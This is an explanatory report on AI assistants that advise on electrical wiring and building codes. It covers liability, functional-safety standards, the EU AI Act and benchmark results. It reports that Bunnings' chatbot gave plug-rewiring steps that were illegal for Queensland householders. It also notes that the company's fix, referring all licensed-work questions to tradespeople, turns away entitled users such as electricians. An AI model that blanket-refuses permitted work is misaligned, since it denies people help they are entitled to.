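In 2025 a Queensland customer asked the AI assistant of Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, how to replace the plug on an extension cord, and the assistant gave six steps. Booth, a journalist at the trade site Internet Retailing, reported that only a licensed electrician may do that job in Queensland. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists the story as *Bunnings addresses ‘illegal advice’ from its AI chatbot* (2025).

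The assistant clearly got the law wrong when it gave instructions for this job. Queensland Government's *Don't do your own electrical work* lists "replacing a plug on the end of an extension lead" among the jobs that need a licence. State law also requires shops, including online ones, to warn customers at the point of sale against doing such work themselves. WorkSafe Queensland's *Don't DIY warning signs* includes plugs and cord extension sockets among the products that need a sign.

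The news report does not reproduce the six steps, so it is unknown whether they were also technically wrong. They could have contained mistakes that lead to swapped wires, a loose earth or a badly clamped cord that pulls out of its terminals. If the steps were correct, an English householder or a Queensland electrician could have followed them lawfully. They were illegal for the customer to follow only because of where the customer lived and because they lacked the required licence, and the question mentioned neither.

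A test of such a tool needs to mark wiring accuracy and compliance with the licence rule separately. An electrician who checked only the wiring in those steps would have passed them, while a check of the licence rule alone would not have caught a swapped wire. The penalties in Queensland do not closely match the technical danger. An unlicensed householder who fits the plug perfectly risks ten times the fine that the regulation sets for a licensed electrician who breaks the wiring rules. However, an electrician whose work is unsafe also risks the much larger penalties in the Act.

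Bunnings accepted that its assistant had given guidance on licensed work. Gen Elliott, its chief information officer, said the company had immediately strengthened its safeguards so that the assistant would refer any request about electrical, plumbing or other licensed work to a qualified tradesperson. A spokesperson said feedback had been mostly positive, but that any AI model carried "a small risk of an incorrect or unexpected response". The company also put a notice above the chat box that advice is general and that licensed work needs a tradesperson. Booth does not mention any injury or prosecution.

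The fix is sensible for a shop that serves the public in several states, because the shop doesn't have to work out where each customer lives. But it also means refusing some people who were entitled to an answer, such as a licensed electrician asking about a plug.

In its terms for the assistant, still online in June 2026, Bunnings offers it "as-is" and says it is powered by another company's language model. Under the terms, users rely on its answers at their "sole risk". They may use it for DIY information, but Bunnings says this guidance "does not constitute advice". Bunnings also acknowledges that Australian consumer law gives customers guarantees that the company cannot exclude.

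According to the same terms, the DIY guidance comes from the retailer's main website and its Workshop site. Bunnings Workshop has a page with the regulator's list of licensed jobs, which includes work on an extension-lead plug. If that page was already online in 2025, the assistant gave the wrong answer even though its sources included the right one.

### Who could be liable for the harm

Suppose an electrician asks a model about the 48-ampere charger, installs 8 AWG NM-B cable as it suggests, and the cable starts a fire that injures a tenant. The tenant, who never used the model or agreed to its terms, would most naturally sue the electrician. In all three systems, the tenant would have to show that the electrician owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent electrician, and so caused the injury. An electrician who did not look up the cable's ampacity falls below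 that standard whether the wrong size came from a model, a forum or a colleague. In many American states, breaking an adopted safety code is negligence in itself or evidence of it.

A design office that supplied the size could be liable alongside the installer, and so could a reviewer who approved it. The office might argue that careful firms now use the same model. Courts give weight to common professional practice but can reject a practice that does not withstand scrutiny, so the office would need evidence of how well the model performs and what checks the office ran. A future claimant might also argue that a firm was liable for not using a cheap, reliable checking tool, just as an American court in 1932 held tug owners liable for lacking weather radios that few tugs yet carried.

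A retailer does not do the wiring, but its assistant may be the only adviser a householder consults. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misstated a refund rule, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim about money, so it is a weak guide to how a court would treat a fire, but it suggests that a company will struggle to avoid responsibility for what its assistant says. A court may still reduce a householder's damages if they ignored a warning. In Queensland the retailer could also argue that the customer broke the law by doing the job, though that argument would be awkward for a company whose assistant had supplied the instructions.

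Disclaimers have less force against an injury claim than their wording suggests. Under British law, a business cannot use a term or notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Terms also bind only the people who agreed to them, not the tenant, the neighbour or the next owner of the house. A warning can still help the business, because it affects whether it was reasonable for the user to rely on the answer.

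Such terms matter much more between businesses. Under the terms in CivicPlus' *CodeComply*, a tool that helps officials review building plans, outputs are informational only and do not determine that a plan complies with any code. Another supplier offers an AI fire-code assistant modelled on the expertise of one engineer, Wayne Moore. Its page, *Is the AI a substitute for a fire protection engineer?*, promises reliable answers at 2 a.m. before an inspection but leaves final decisions to a licensed engineer and the local authority. Software contracts also commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees, so a contractor who pays for a burnt house may recover no more than that from the supplier.

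### Whether a wrong answer is a defective product

The injured tenant might try to sue the model's developer under product liability law, which in its strict form does not require proof of carelessness. American courts have long distinguished products from ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected such a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A cable size given by a model resembles both the book and the charts in some ways. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot, but only over defects in the app, not the ideas it expressed.

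The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, even when the user reaches it through the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. If an app contains another company's model, the makers of both can be liable. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

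A claimant under the directive must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows that it is likely. A court must also presume a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements, which could include those of the EU AI Act. A contract cannot exclude this liability, so wording such as "sole risk" would not defeat an injury claim.

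However, the directive's preamble excludes mere information, such as the content of e-books, from the definition of a product. A developer could compare a wrong cable size to a misprint in a handbook. The claimant would reply that the software calculated the size for that particular house, which is what people use it for. This reply seems strong for a tool sold to size cables but weaker for a general chatbot. No court has yet had the chance to rule on the question.

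Wiring claims may also come too late, because they normally expire ten years after the product reached the market and a faulty cable can be in a wall for longer. The directive allows 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, but that extension would not cover a sudden fire in year twelve.

A directive works through national laws, which the 27 member states must have in place by the same 9 December. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, and the older national law continues to apply. A firm therefore needs to check the statute in each country where it operates. It should also ask when the supplier released the version it uses, because software that reached the market before 9 December stays under the old rules unless it changes substantially. The directive does not apply in England, and Britain's Consumer Protection Act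 1987 probably does not cover software supplied without a physical product.

### What electrical bodies and insurers have published on AI

NFPA sells an AI assistant for its own codes. In January 2026 it launched a new version of its LiNK platform, which *NFPA Unveils NFPA LiNK® 3.0 Advancing Digital Transformation* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) describes as having AI "at its core". In its brochure, NFPA promises that the assistant, CASI, offers "no guesswork, just instant clarity and confidence". NFPA's president, Jim Pauley, said that users "can trust the information" because it comes from official NFPA material (PHCPPros, *NFPA Unveils NFPA LiNK 3.0*). Two years earlier, NFPA Journal (2024) reported a continuing debate over whether AI could ever master the code's subtleties as a human can.

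This is marketing, not guidance on when an electrician may rely on an AI answer. NFPA does not appear to have issued such guidance. An AI that draws on the official text is less likely to make up a rule, but the text cannot show which edition a city has adopted or how the city's inspector interprets a disputed section.

The IET publishes BS 7671 jointly with BSI, but the human experts on its technical helpline work under a warning that the institution "has no authority to interpret the requirements of BS 7671". Members have argued about AI answers in a forum thread, *Ai and 7671*, where one pointed out that an AI reply about a voltage factor had given only one of the factor's uses. The IET itself seems to have published no position on the matter. An AI working group at the Engineering Council, which oversees the registration of British engineers, has made recommendations on registration,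 ethics and standards, but they are for engineers in general. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2025) is for energy companies and does not deal with wiring in buildings.

American state licensing boards and Queensland's electrical regulator appear to have no specific rule on AI-assisted wiring, so the ordinary rules on licences, competence and certificates still apply.

Insurers have moved toward excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, though these are not aimed at electricians. Householders face an older problem. Queensland's regulator warns that an insurer may refuse a fire claim if illegal electrical work caused the damage. Before the first job, a contractor should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers a design error that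 came from a language model.

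## What functional safety standards and AI law require of the model

Licences, permits and certificates apply to the people who do the work, while the software is subject to the standards for electronic safety equipment and, in Europe, the AI Act. Both place strict requirements on a model that can switch a circuit off, but very few on one that only recommends a cable.

### IEC 61508 and its safety integrity levels

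IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic systems that protect people from hazards. Such a system performs a safety function, which brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specific hazard arises. Examples include closing a gas valve when the flame goes out and disconnecting a battery that overheats. The current edition dates from 2010. Its software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), covers the programs inside the safety system and the tools for developing it.

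The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). If a function has to act no more than about once a year, its level limits the chance of a dangerous failure each time. If it has to act more often or continuously, the level limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Chance of failure each time the function is needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
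| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

If 10,000 houses each had a controller that had to cut off one overload a year, the controllers would fail to cut off between 100 and 1,000 overloads a year at SIL 1, and between one and ten at SIL 3.

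A supplier cannot claim SIL 2 for a model just because it answers 99.9% of design questions correctly, even though one error in 1,000 is at the edge of that band. Engineers can measure how quickly a relay wears out, but software fails every time it receives an input that exposes its mistake. IEC (2025), the draft of the standard's next edition, states that nobody can generally quantify the probability of such failures. It allows a developer to claim the target figure only after meeting all the requirements for specifying, designing and testing the system.

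A long record of use can sometimes support the claim instead. *IEC 61508* (EL-Sayed, 2024), a set of slides from the testing company UL Solutions, shows how much use that takes. If software fails on average once in *T* hours, the chance that it fails within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/T). For the strict end of SIL 1, *T* is a million hours. Supporting the claim with 95% confidence then requires about 3 million hours without a failure, and 99% confidence requires 4.6 million. One controller would need 342 years to collect the 3 million hours, and 1,000 controllers would need 125 days. Each higher SIL multiplies the hours by ten. The record does not support the claim if the software changes during that time, or if the new buildings differ much from those where the record was collected.

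### Which wiring tools fall under the standard

A model that recommends 4 AWG cable for a car charger performs no safety function. Its work ends before anyone switches the circuit on, and if the circuit later overloads, the breaker has to disconnect it. Breakers have their own product standards, and the wiring rules cover the choice of cable. A model comes under the functional safety standard IEC 61508 when its output decides whether something disconnects, for example if it reads battery room temperatures and chooses when to open the main switch.

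The draft scope of the standard's next edition, which BSI published for comment, excludes a single system that can meet the tolerable risk on its own and needs less than SIL 1 to do so. A home controller that removes only a little risk may therefore be out of scope, even though it switches circuits. The draft also excludes electric shock from the safety equipment itself. This exclusion applies only to shocks from the controller's own electronics, so a controller that disconnects a dangerous circuit elsewhere remains in scope.

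The developer of a system for a battery room would use an existing language model rather than build one, and would have to justify using it. Guidance for assessors from The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, gives three routes for justifying existing software. The first is to show that its makers followed IEC 61508, which no developer of a large language model is known to have done. The second is to show that the software is proven in use, which requires auditable counts of the copies in service, a database of reported faults and an operating pattern similar to the new one. Sales of untraceable licences do not count. A supplier that changes its hosted model every few months would need a quantitative justification for treating the versions as one product. The third route is to assess a development process that did not follow the standard, which requires records that only the model's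 developer has. The guidance does not allow software in a safety system without evidence.

Customers and certification bodies rely heavily on IEC 61508, although it is not law. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), by the Finnish consultancy Gofore, notes that the standard is not harmonised under any EU directive, so following it does not create a legal presumption that a product complies.

### Technology classes and usage levels

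In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report contains guidance, not requirements, and gives an example of how to classify an AI component by its technology and use.

A component's technology class depends on what engineers can demonstrate. In class I, existing safety standards are enough to develop and review the component. In class II they are not, but engineers can identify extra methods that fill the gap. In class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently. One product can contain components from several classes. The ordinary code libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the trained network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

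The usage levels describe what the AI does.

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Runs inside the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Runs inside the safety system but makes no automatic decisions, as in some diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps only to develop the safety system, and the resulting function can decide automatically |
| B2 | Helps only to develop the safety system, and the resulting function cannot decide automatically |
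| C | Has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Has no part in the safety function and is separated so that it cannot affect it |

Class I technology can use existing methods at every level. Class II technology must meet additional requirements at every level except D. Class III technology has a route to compliance only at level D. A component that keeps learning after installation also belongs only at level D, because the other levels assume that training has stopped.

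The following placements of three building tools are inferences from these definitions, not rulings by ISO or IEC.

Strictly, a design assistant that proposes cable sizes falls outside the scheme. The technical report distinguishes three ways to reduce risk (safer design, protective devices, and information for users) but provides methods only for protective devices. Choosing a thicker cable is safer design, and warning a householder is information. The assistant is closest to B2, since it works before the installation exists and a cable makes no decisions. If it wrote the trip settings for an automatic load controller, it would be at B1.

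A drawing checker also fits B2 if the drawings show a safety system that makes no automatic decisions, and B1 if they show one that does, such as an automatic emergency shutdown. For drawings of ordinary sockets and lights, the scheme applies only by analogy.

A live load controller could be at any of several levels. Suppose a house has a 100-ampere supply, 80 amperes of other load and a 48-ampere charger. If the model alone prevents the 128-ampere total from overheating the supply cable, it is at level A1. If an ordinary main breaker protects the cable and the model only delays charging so that the breaker rarely trips, an example in the technical report suggests level C, which includes AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The controller would be at level D only if even its failure could not affect the breaker's work.

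The distinction between levels C and D matters a great deal for class III technology, and even specialists apply it loosely. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) present an AI system for refuelling ships with hydrogen. It predicts how a leak will spread so that operators can act before the gas reaches a flammable concentration and triggers an emergency shutdown. They put the AI at level D because a conventional controller runs the shutdown independently. But the forecasts are meant to make shutdowns rarer, which looks like the technical report's description of level C. The independent shutdown is still a good design, and it protects the crew at either level.

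### Whether language models belong in class III

A general language model that makes safety decisions from free text or photographs currently belongs in class III. Nobody can write down what it should do for every possible request, so a tester has no complete specification to test it against. Tests cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and a small change in wording can change the answer.

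There is a case for class II when the task is very narrow. Suppose the form for the 48-ampere charger allows 10 current settings, 2 wiring methods, 2 terminal markings, 6 temperature bands, 3 states of insulation and 4 bundle sizes, which makes 2,880 combinations. A firm could freeze the model, remove the randomness from its replies, and test every combination. But it would then have a list of 2,880 correct answers, which a few lines of ordinary code could look up without any AI. A language model is more useful for understanding a vague request or a bad photograph, and the case for class II is weaker there because the possible inputs cannot be listed.

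Better models alone will not settle this, because a component's class depends on the methods available for showing that it is safe. Even a model that was right every time could remain in class III until someone found a way to demonstrate it. Anton Alexeev, who wrote the article for Gofore, expects the subject to be ready around the time a reliable app can tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. He considers it an open question how much statistical testing such software needs.

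### The third edition of IEC 61508

The next edition of IEC 61508 will mention AI but set few requirements for it. BSI's draft of Part 1 applies to class I software and, together with further requirements from a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II software. It gives no compliance route for class III software, although a note allows SILs for the hardware that runs it.

The draft of Part 3, on software, is inconsistent with this, because the scope published by BSI lists class III alongside class II as software the part covers. This is probably a drafting error, since the list of changes in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) includes only references to outside guidance on AI. A supplier could still quote the scope as evidence that the standard covers its language model. Anyone who hears that claim should ask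 which requirements the supplier followed for class III.

Neither document appears to have been published yet. Voting on the final text of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and the edition was still in development in the middle of that month (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The comment period for Part 3 of TS 22440, which contains worked examples, ended on 10 April 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft. Until both documents are published, even a developer with a good argument for class II has no finished set of extra requirements to follow.

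For design assistants, TS 22440 may prove the more useful of the two because BSI says it covers AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions, as well as AI that runs inside them.

### Offline support tools

An engineer building a safety controller uses many programs that never run inside it, such as text editors, compilers and test software. IEC 61508 calls these offline support tools. They are the standard's closest match for a design assistant, which is also used during design and has no part in running the installation.

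The 2010 edition has three classes of tool. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that ends up in the safety system's running code. A T2 tool tests or checks the design, so its errors can leave a defect undiscovered but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that becomes part of the running code, so its errors can introduce a defect.

A drawing checker resembles a T2 tool, because the danger is that it can miss errors. A cable-sizing assistant resembles a T3 tool, because an electrician installs what it proposes. However, a literal reading of the standard would put the assistant in T1, which includes design tools that generate no code. EL-Sayed criticises this part of the standard because a T1 tool needs no qualification or risk analysis, even when its errors affect safety. A firm that borrows the scheme for wiring should classify the assistant by its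 effect and treat it as T3.

For a T3 tool, the engineer must justify the choice, have evidence that the tool does what its specification or documentation describes, and record the validation results. The engineer must also guard against failures that the tool might cause and qualify each new version. The specification and version requirements are difficult to meet with a language model. A developer's general description of a chatbot does not cover details such as the 60 °C column for NM-B cable, so the firm has to use its own description of the permitted task as the specification and record test results against it. If the supplier can replace a hosted model without notice, the firm may be using a tool that it has never tested, so it needs a fixed version or a contract that promises warning of changes.

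In practice the evidence can be weak. EL-Sayed's sample entry for a SIL 2 product justifies the compiler by its good reputation in the industry and the developers' success with it on many projects. A popular chatbot could easily meet that standard. But a compiler at least follows a published language definition and normally turns the same source code into the same program. Popularity is much weaker evidence for a model, because its users may never discover that a cable it recommended was too thin.

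The third edition replaces the three classes with a scheme that gives credit for checking. EL-Sayed describes a draft that sets a required level of confidence, from 1 to 4, based on the kind of harm a tool can do, the safety level of the function it serves, and how well the user can detect its errors. For a tool that generates part of the safety function, the draft levels are as follows.

| Safety level of the function | Errors detected in the tool's own input or output | Errors detected only in later results | Neither |
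|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None required | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | None required | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

At confidence level 1, the draft strongly recommends little more than a usage plan, a classification and user documentation. At level 4, it also strongly recommends a specification of the tool's architecture and tests of each module. A language model has no obvious equivalent of either, because its behaviour comes from billions of trained parameters rather than specified modules. Checking every output is therefore far more realistic than qualifying the model.

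In the charger example, a second electrician recalculating the cable size from the same form is a direct check. Electrical tests after installation count as later detection for a missing earth, but not for a cable that is too thin, because it passes them. The same tool would therefore need different levels of confidence for different errors.

### When the EU AI Act treats a building tool as high-risk

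The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. It also applies to suppliers outside the EU that sell there. Giving dangerous advice does not make a system high-risk, but a building tool can be classed as high-risk in two ways.

One way is through product law. The AI must be a product covered by certain listed EU laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The laws on lifts and gas appliances are listed, so a model that controlled a lift's brakes could easily qualify. Most AI in household wiring products does not qualify, because the Low Voltage Directive, which covers breakers and many chargers, is not listed, and neither are the rules for construction products such as cables. A charger with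 Wi-Fi does come under a listed law, on radio equipment, but its maker can normally assess its electrical safety without an outside body.

An AI system can also be high-risk because it is used in critical infrastructure. The Act lists AI used as a safety component in managing and operating the supply of electricity, gas, water and heating. A network operator's model that disconnects overloaded lines would probably count. A controller for one family's car charger probably would not, though this is less clear if a utility uses the same software to control 50,000 chargers and protect its transformers. The Act also lists critical digital infrastructure, and its preamble gives the fire-alarm controls of a cloud computing centre as an example. The same controls in an ordinary office would not be high-risk on this ground.

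A cable-sizing assistant or drawing checker for ordinary buildings normally fits neither description. The supplier of a chatbot must still make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI, and the developer of the underlying general-purpose model must give technical information to companies that build on it.

The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. The Act sets no maximum error rate, and suppliers of systems used in electricity supply assess their own compliance. If a company gives a high-risk purpose to a general-purpose model that was not high-risk, it takes on the supplier's duties, as a utility would if it connected a general chatbot to its switchgear.

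The 2024 text applied these duties to electricity supply from 2 August 2026 and to products under the listed laws from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a "digital omnibus" amendment that postpones these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A firm should confirm the new dates in the consolidated text of the Act, because the duties for electricity supply would already apply under the original timetable.

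### Wiring robots and the Machinery Regulation

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers robots that drill, pull cable or tighten terminals. It requires an outside assessment when a safety function depends on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether that wording covers a model that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

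Machines that work with some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and space. People must be able to correct them at any time. Software that makes their safety decisions must record data about those decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. A manufacturer can avoid much of the difficulty by letting the language model plan the job while a conventional controller stops the machine's arm when a hand comes near. The May 2026 agreement was also meant to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of AI rules by leaving most requirements for machinery to this regulation.

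These requirements protect people near the robot while it works. A robot could meet all of them and still leave a loose terminal behind the plaster. That defect falls under the wiring rules and is the responsibility of whoever certifies the installation.

### Standards and gaps by type of tool

The match between tool and standard is partly a matter of inference, especially for the design tools.

| Tool | Governing standard or law | Gap |
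|---|---|---|
| Assistant that proposes cable sizes | Wiring rules for the finished design; IEC 61508's T3 requirements by analogy | No binding standard for evidence about the model |
| Model that writes code or settings for a safety controller | IEC 61508-3, as a T3 tool | No full specification to test against; hosted versions can change |
| Drawing checker | IEC 61508-3, as a T2 tool, if the drawings show a safety system; otherwise wiring rules only | No required rate of detecting defects |
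| Load controller that is the only protection | IEC 61508; usage level A1 | No route for class III software |
| Load controller with an independent breaker | Product standards for the breaker; usage level C or D for the AI | Unclear boundary between C and D |
| Model that protects a public electricity network | EU AI Act, probably as high-risk; IEC 61508 | The Act sets no failure rate, and IEC 61508 has no route for class III |
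| Wiring robot | EU Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027 | Does not cover the quality of the wiring |

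## How well models have done on electrical and building-code tasks

There appears to be no rigorous public English-language test of language models on wiring rules or electricians' licensing exams. Question sets drawn from Korean or Chinese licence exams may cover some of this material, though under different codes. The best evidence comes from related work on fire codes, circuit boards, construction safety calculations and building drawings. Most of it concerns models that were at least about a year old by December 2026.

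Better benchmarks exist for other professions. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tests language models on the written exam for American nuclear reactor operators and holds them to the human pass mark of 80%. *EEE-Bench* (2024) covers ten electrical engineering subjects, from circuit theory to control systems, but leaves out wiring rules. The best model tested, GPT-4o, scored 46.78%, which doesn't show how well models released two years later would do.

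A licensing exam would also allow a comparison with human candidates. In Texas, 2,365 of 8,490 candidates (28%) passed the exam for journeymen, the grade of electrician above apprentice, according to the state licensing department's *Electrician Exam Statistics, Fiscal Year 2024*. In Utah, 44% of 1,259 candidates passed the journeyman code exam in the year to August 2025, with an average score of 71, according to state figures. A model that beat the average candidate could still know the code less well than a working electrician, because candidates who fail don't get a licence. Utah also has practical exams, in which candidates wire a four-way light switch and bend conduit.

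Companies that sell building-code assistants publish comparisons that favour their own products. In October 2025, UpCodes (2025) put 43 questions to its Copilot product and to ChatGPT-5, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. It reported a score of 93% for its own product and an average of 57 points less for the others. UpCodes profits from that result, and the expert who marked the answers knew which tool had produced each one. Only about four questions concerned the electrical code. Sparky AI, which promotes its own tool for the NEC, claims that general chatbots make too many errors for job-site decisions but that people can trust its tool if they verify critical decisions. Neither company's claims are a sound basis for estimating how often a current model gets wiring wrong.

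### Answering questions about a code

The closest thing to an exam on wiring rules is a test on Hong Kong's fire safety code, which Qiu, Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*. They used GPT-5 to draft questions, which two architects and a fire engineer corrected, and kept a question only if two expert reviewers both considered it valid. The team gave 12 models the resulting 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions. They ran the multiple-choice questions twice, once with a prompt that named Hong Kong and once without. Experts also rated the open answers of a few models.

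| Model | Multiple choice, Hong Kong named | Multiple choice, no place named | Mean expert rating for accuracy, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 90% | 83.75% | Not rated |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning on | 89.25% | 86% | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning off | 88.5% | 85.75% | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% | 81.25% | 65.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 78.75% | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (small, open) | 75.5% | 73% | 57.4 |

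GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash in late 2025. The version of Grok is unclear because the paper calls it Grok-4 but lists the identifier "grok-beta".

The last column gives mean ratings, not percentages of correct answers. Raters chose a description for each answer, and each description carried a fixed score: 100 for a fully accurate answer, 90 for a minor inaccuracy, 80 for citing a real but irrelevant clause, 60 for omitting critical information, 30 for fabricated content and 0 for a fundamental misunderstanding. A mean of 60 could come from answers that all omit critical information, or from a model that is fully accurate 60% of the time and completely wrong the other 40%, which would be far more dangerous. For Claude Opus 4.5 to average 65.9, at least 27% of its ratings must have been for problems worse than a minor inaccuracy.

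Several features of the study affect these averages. The team dropped 32 of the 100 open questions because the expert raters disagreed so widely on them, and the remaining 68 may be easier to judge than a typical query. The team also capped each final answer, but not the models' internal reasoning, at 512 tokens (roughly 380 words), which may have led models to leave out details that the raters considered critical. Some raters became more sceptical once they knew that an AI had written the text. Some of the raters' disagreements stem from the code itself, whose provisions Hong Kong's Buildings Department may interpret in different ways, much as American officials do with the rules on cable for car chargers.

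The gap between multiple-choice and open-question scores matters more for wiring than the exact scores, because someone sizing a circuit has no list of answers to choose from. With four options, guessing alone earns 25%, and a model can often rule out the implausible ones. The small Qwen model was 5 points behind GPT-4.1 on multiple choice but almost level with it on open questions. The experts also rated every model higher for clarity than for accuracy, including Claude Opus 4.5, whose clarity rating was 79.4.

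Studies of retrieval often use a less demanding measure than expert judgement. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering*, Aqib, Hamza and colleagues (2025) used 1,436 questions to compare ways of finding the right passage in Canada's building code. They scored each retrieved passage by how similar its text was to the reference passage. Elasticsearch, an established search engine, did best. Qiu and colleagues tried the same similarity measure on finished answers and found no significant correlation with the experts' accuracy ratings. Such a measure rates two clauses as almost identical if they differ only in a number, such as a limit of 30 or 60 amperes.

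### Judging limits and doing calculations

*ElecSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, October 2026) comes closest to testing electrical judgement. Its questions concern microcontroller boards, the small programmable circuits that hobbyists and engineers build into devices. A model must decide whether a proposed operation is safe, hazardous or impossible to judge from the information given. For example, a 9-volt supply is within the 6-to-16-volt range of one Arduino board's power pin but exceeds the 5.5-volt maximum of another's. Some questions change only the board, some move a value to just above or below a limit, and some omit a fact needed to judge safety.

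The test covered six open models with between 0.6 and 12 billion parameters, all from model families released in 2024 or 2025. Without the manufacturer's rules in the prompt, the models averaged 41% to 45%, depending on whether replies had a length limit. With the rules, they averaged 52% to 56%. The best result was 69.5%, from Gemma-3-12B with the rules and a 100-token limit. A program that always answered "hazardous" would have scored 48%, and only two of the 12 results without the rules beat that.

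The explanations were much worse than the verdicts. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 audit 216 of them, and only 29 (13%) applied the manufacturer's limits correctly. The most common fault was relying on the wrong limit. An AI auditor also makes mistakes, but probably too few to change that conclusion.

Readers should not apply these percentages to mains wiring or to leading models. The largest model in the test would run on a good home computer, and the models behind the main chatbots are far more capable. Wiring is also harder because a cable size depends on several corrections in sequence, while a board question usually depends on a single number from a datasheet. But there is far more text about house wiring than about any one board, so a model is more likely to have learned the rules. The kinds of mistake carry over better than the rates, so a firm testing a much larger model should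 still check how it handles values close to a limit and questions with a missing fact.

Asking a model to write a calculator adds another source of error. Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, simulated people on a building site requesting their own safety tools. An AI model wrote 150 requests in the style of a safety manager, a foreman or a worker, and three other models each wrote a script for every request. Of the 450 scripts, 384 ran without crashing, but 174 of those (45.3%) applied American workplace safety rules incorrectly with no sign of the error.

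One foreman asked whether scaffold planks would hold two men. The script assumed that each worker weighed 180 pounds and that a plank could hold 500 pounds. It rated the planks safe because the combined weight of 360 pounds was below 500. The regulation requires a scaffold to support four times the intended load, which is 1,440 pounds here. The arithmetic was right, so nothing in the output would have alerted the foreman to the missing safety factor.

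Silent error rates were 35.3% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 41.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.3% for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini also had the highest share of scripts that ran (94.7%), so whether a script runs is a poor guide to whether its answer is safe. All three are small, cheap models from 2024 or 2025, and each had one attempt. Current leading models would very likely do better, but nobody has published a repeat of the test with them.

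The 45.3% is an estimate by an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which marked the scripts without the text of the regulations. Two software developers marked a sample of 90 scripts, and their marks closely matched Gemini's, but neither was a safety specialist. Uddin, an authorised safety trainer, checked three worked examples against the regulations, including the scaffold one. Electrical safety was among the topics, but Uddin gives no separate figure for it.

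### Checking a whole design

Some results are more favourable. In *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling*, Madireddy, Kim and colleagues (2025) connected GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models to Revit, a program that architects use to model buildings. The models turned building-code requirements into scripts, which checked a house and an office for problems such as rooms with the wrong dimensions. Madireddy and colleagues report that this took less time than manual checking and improved accuracy. Revit has an advantage over a photograph or a PDF because it stores the size of each room as data, so the model does not have to read it from an image. But two buildings are too few to estimate how often such a system would miss a violation.

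Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, tested how well models could outline programs that check compliance with Singapore's rules on fire safety, drainage and sewerage. Human programmers had already turned these rules into working checks, and the models had to write the outline of each program, with its functions named but left empty. They found that leading general models struggled to match the human outlines even after seeing examples, while a small model they had trained for the task came closer.

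That comparison favours the trained model because its training included 664 outlines from the same codes, from which it could learn how the programmers named and arranged functions. A general model might organise a correct program differently and score lower for it. The outlines also contain no limits or calculations, so a perfect match would not show that the finished program could distinguish a safe building from an unsafe one.

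### Right once and right every time

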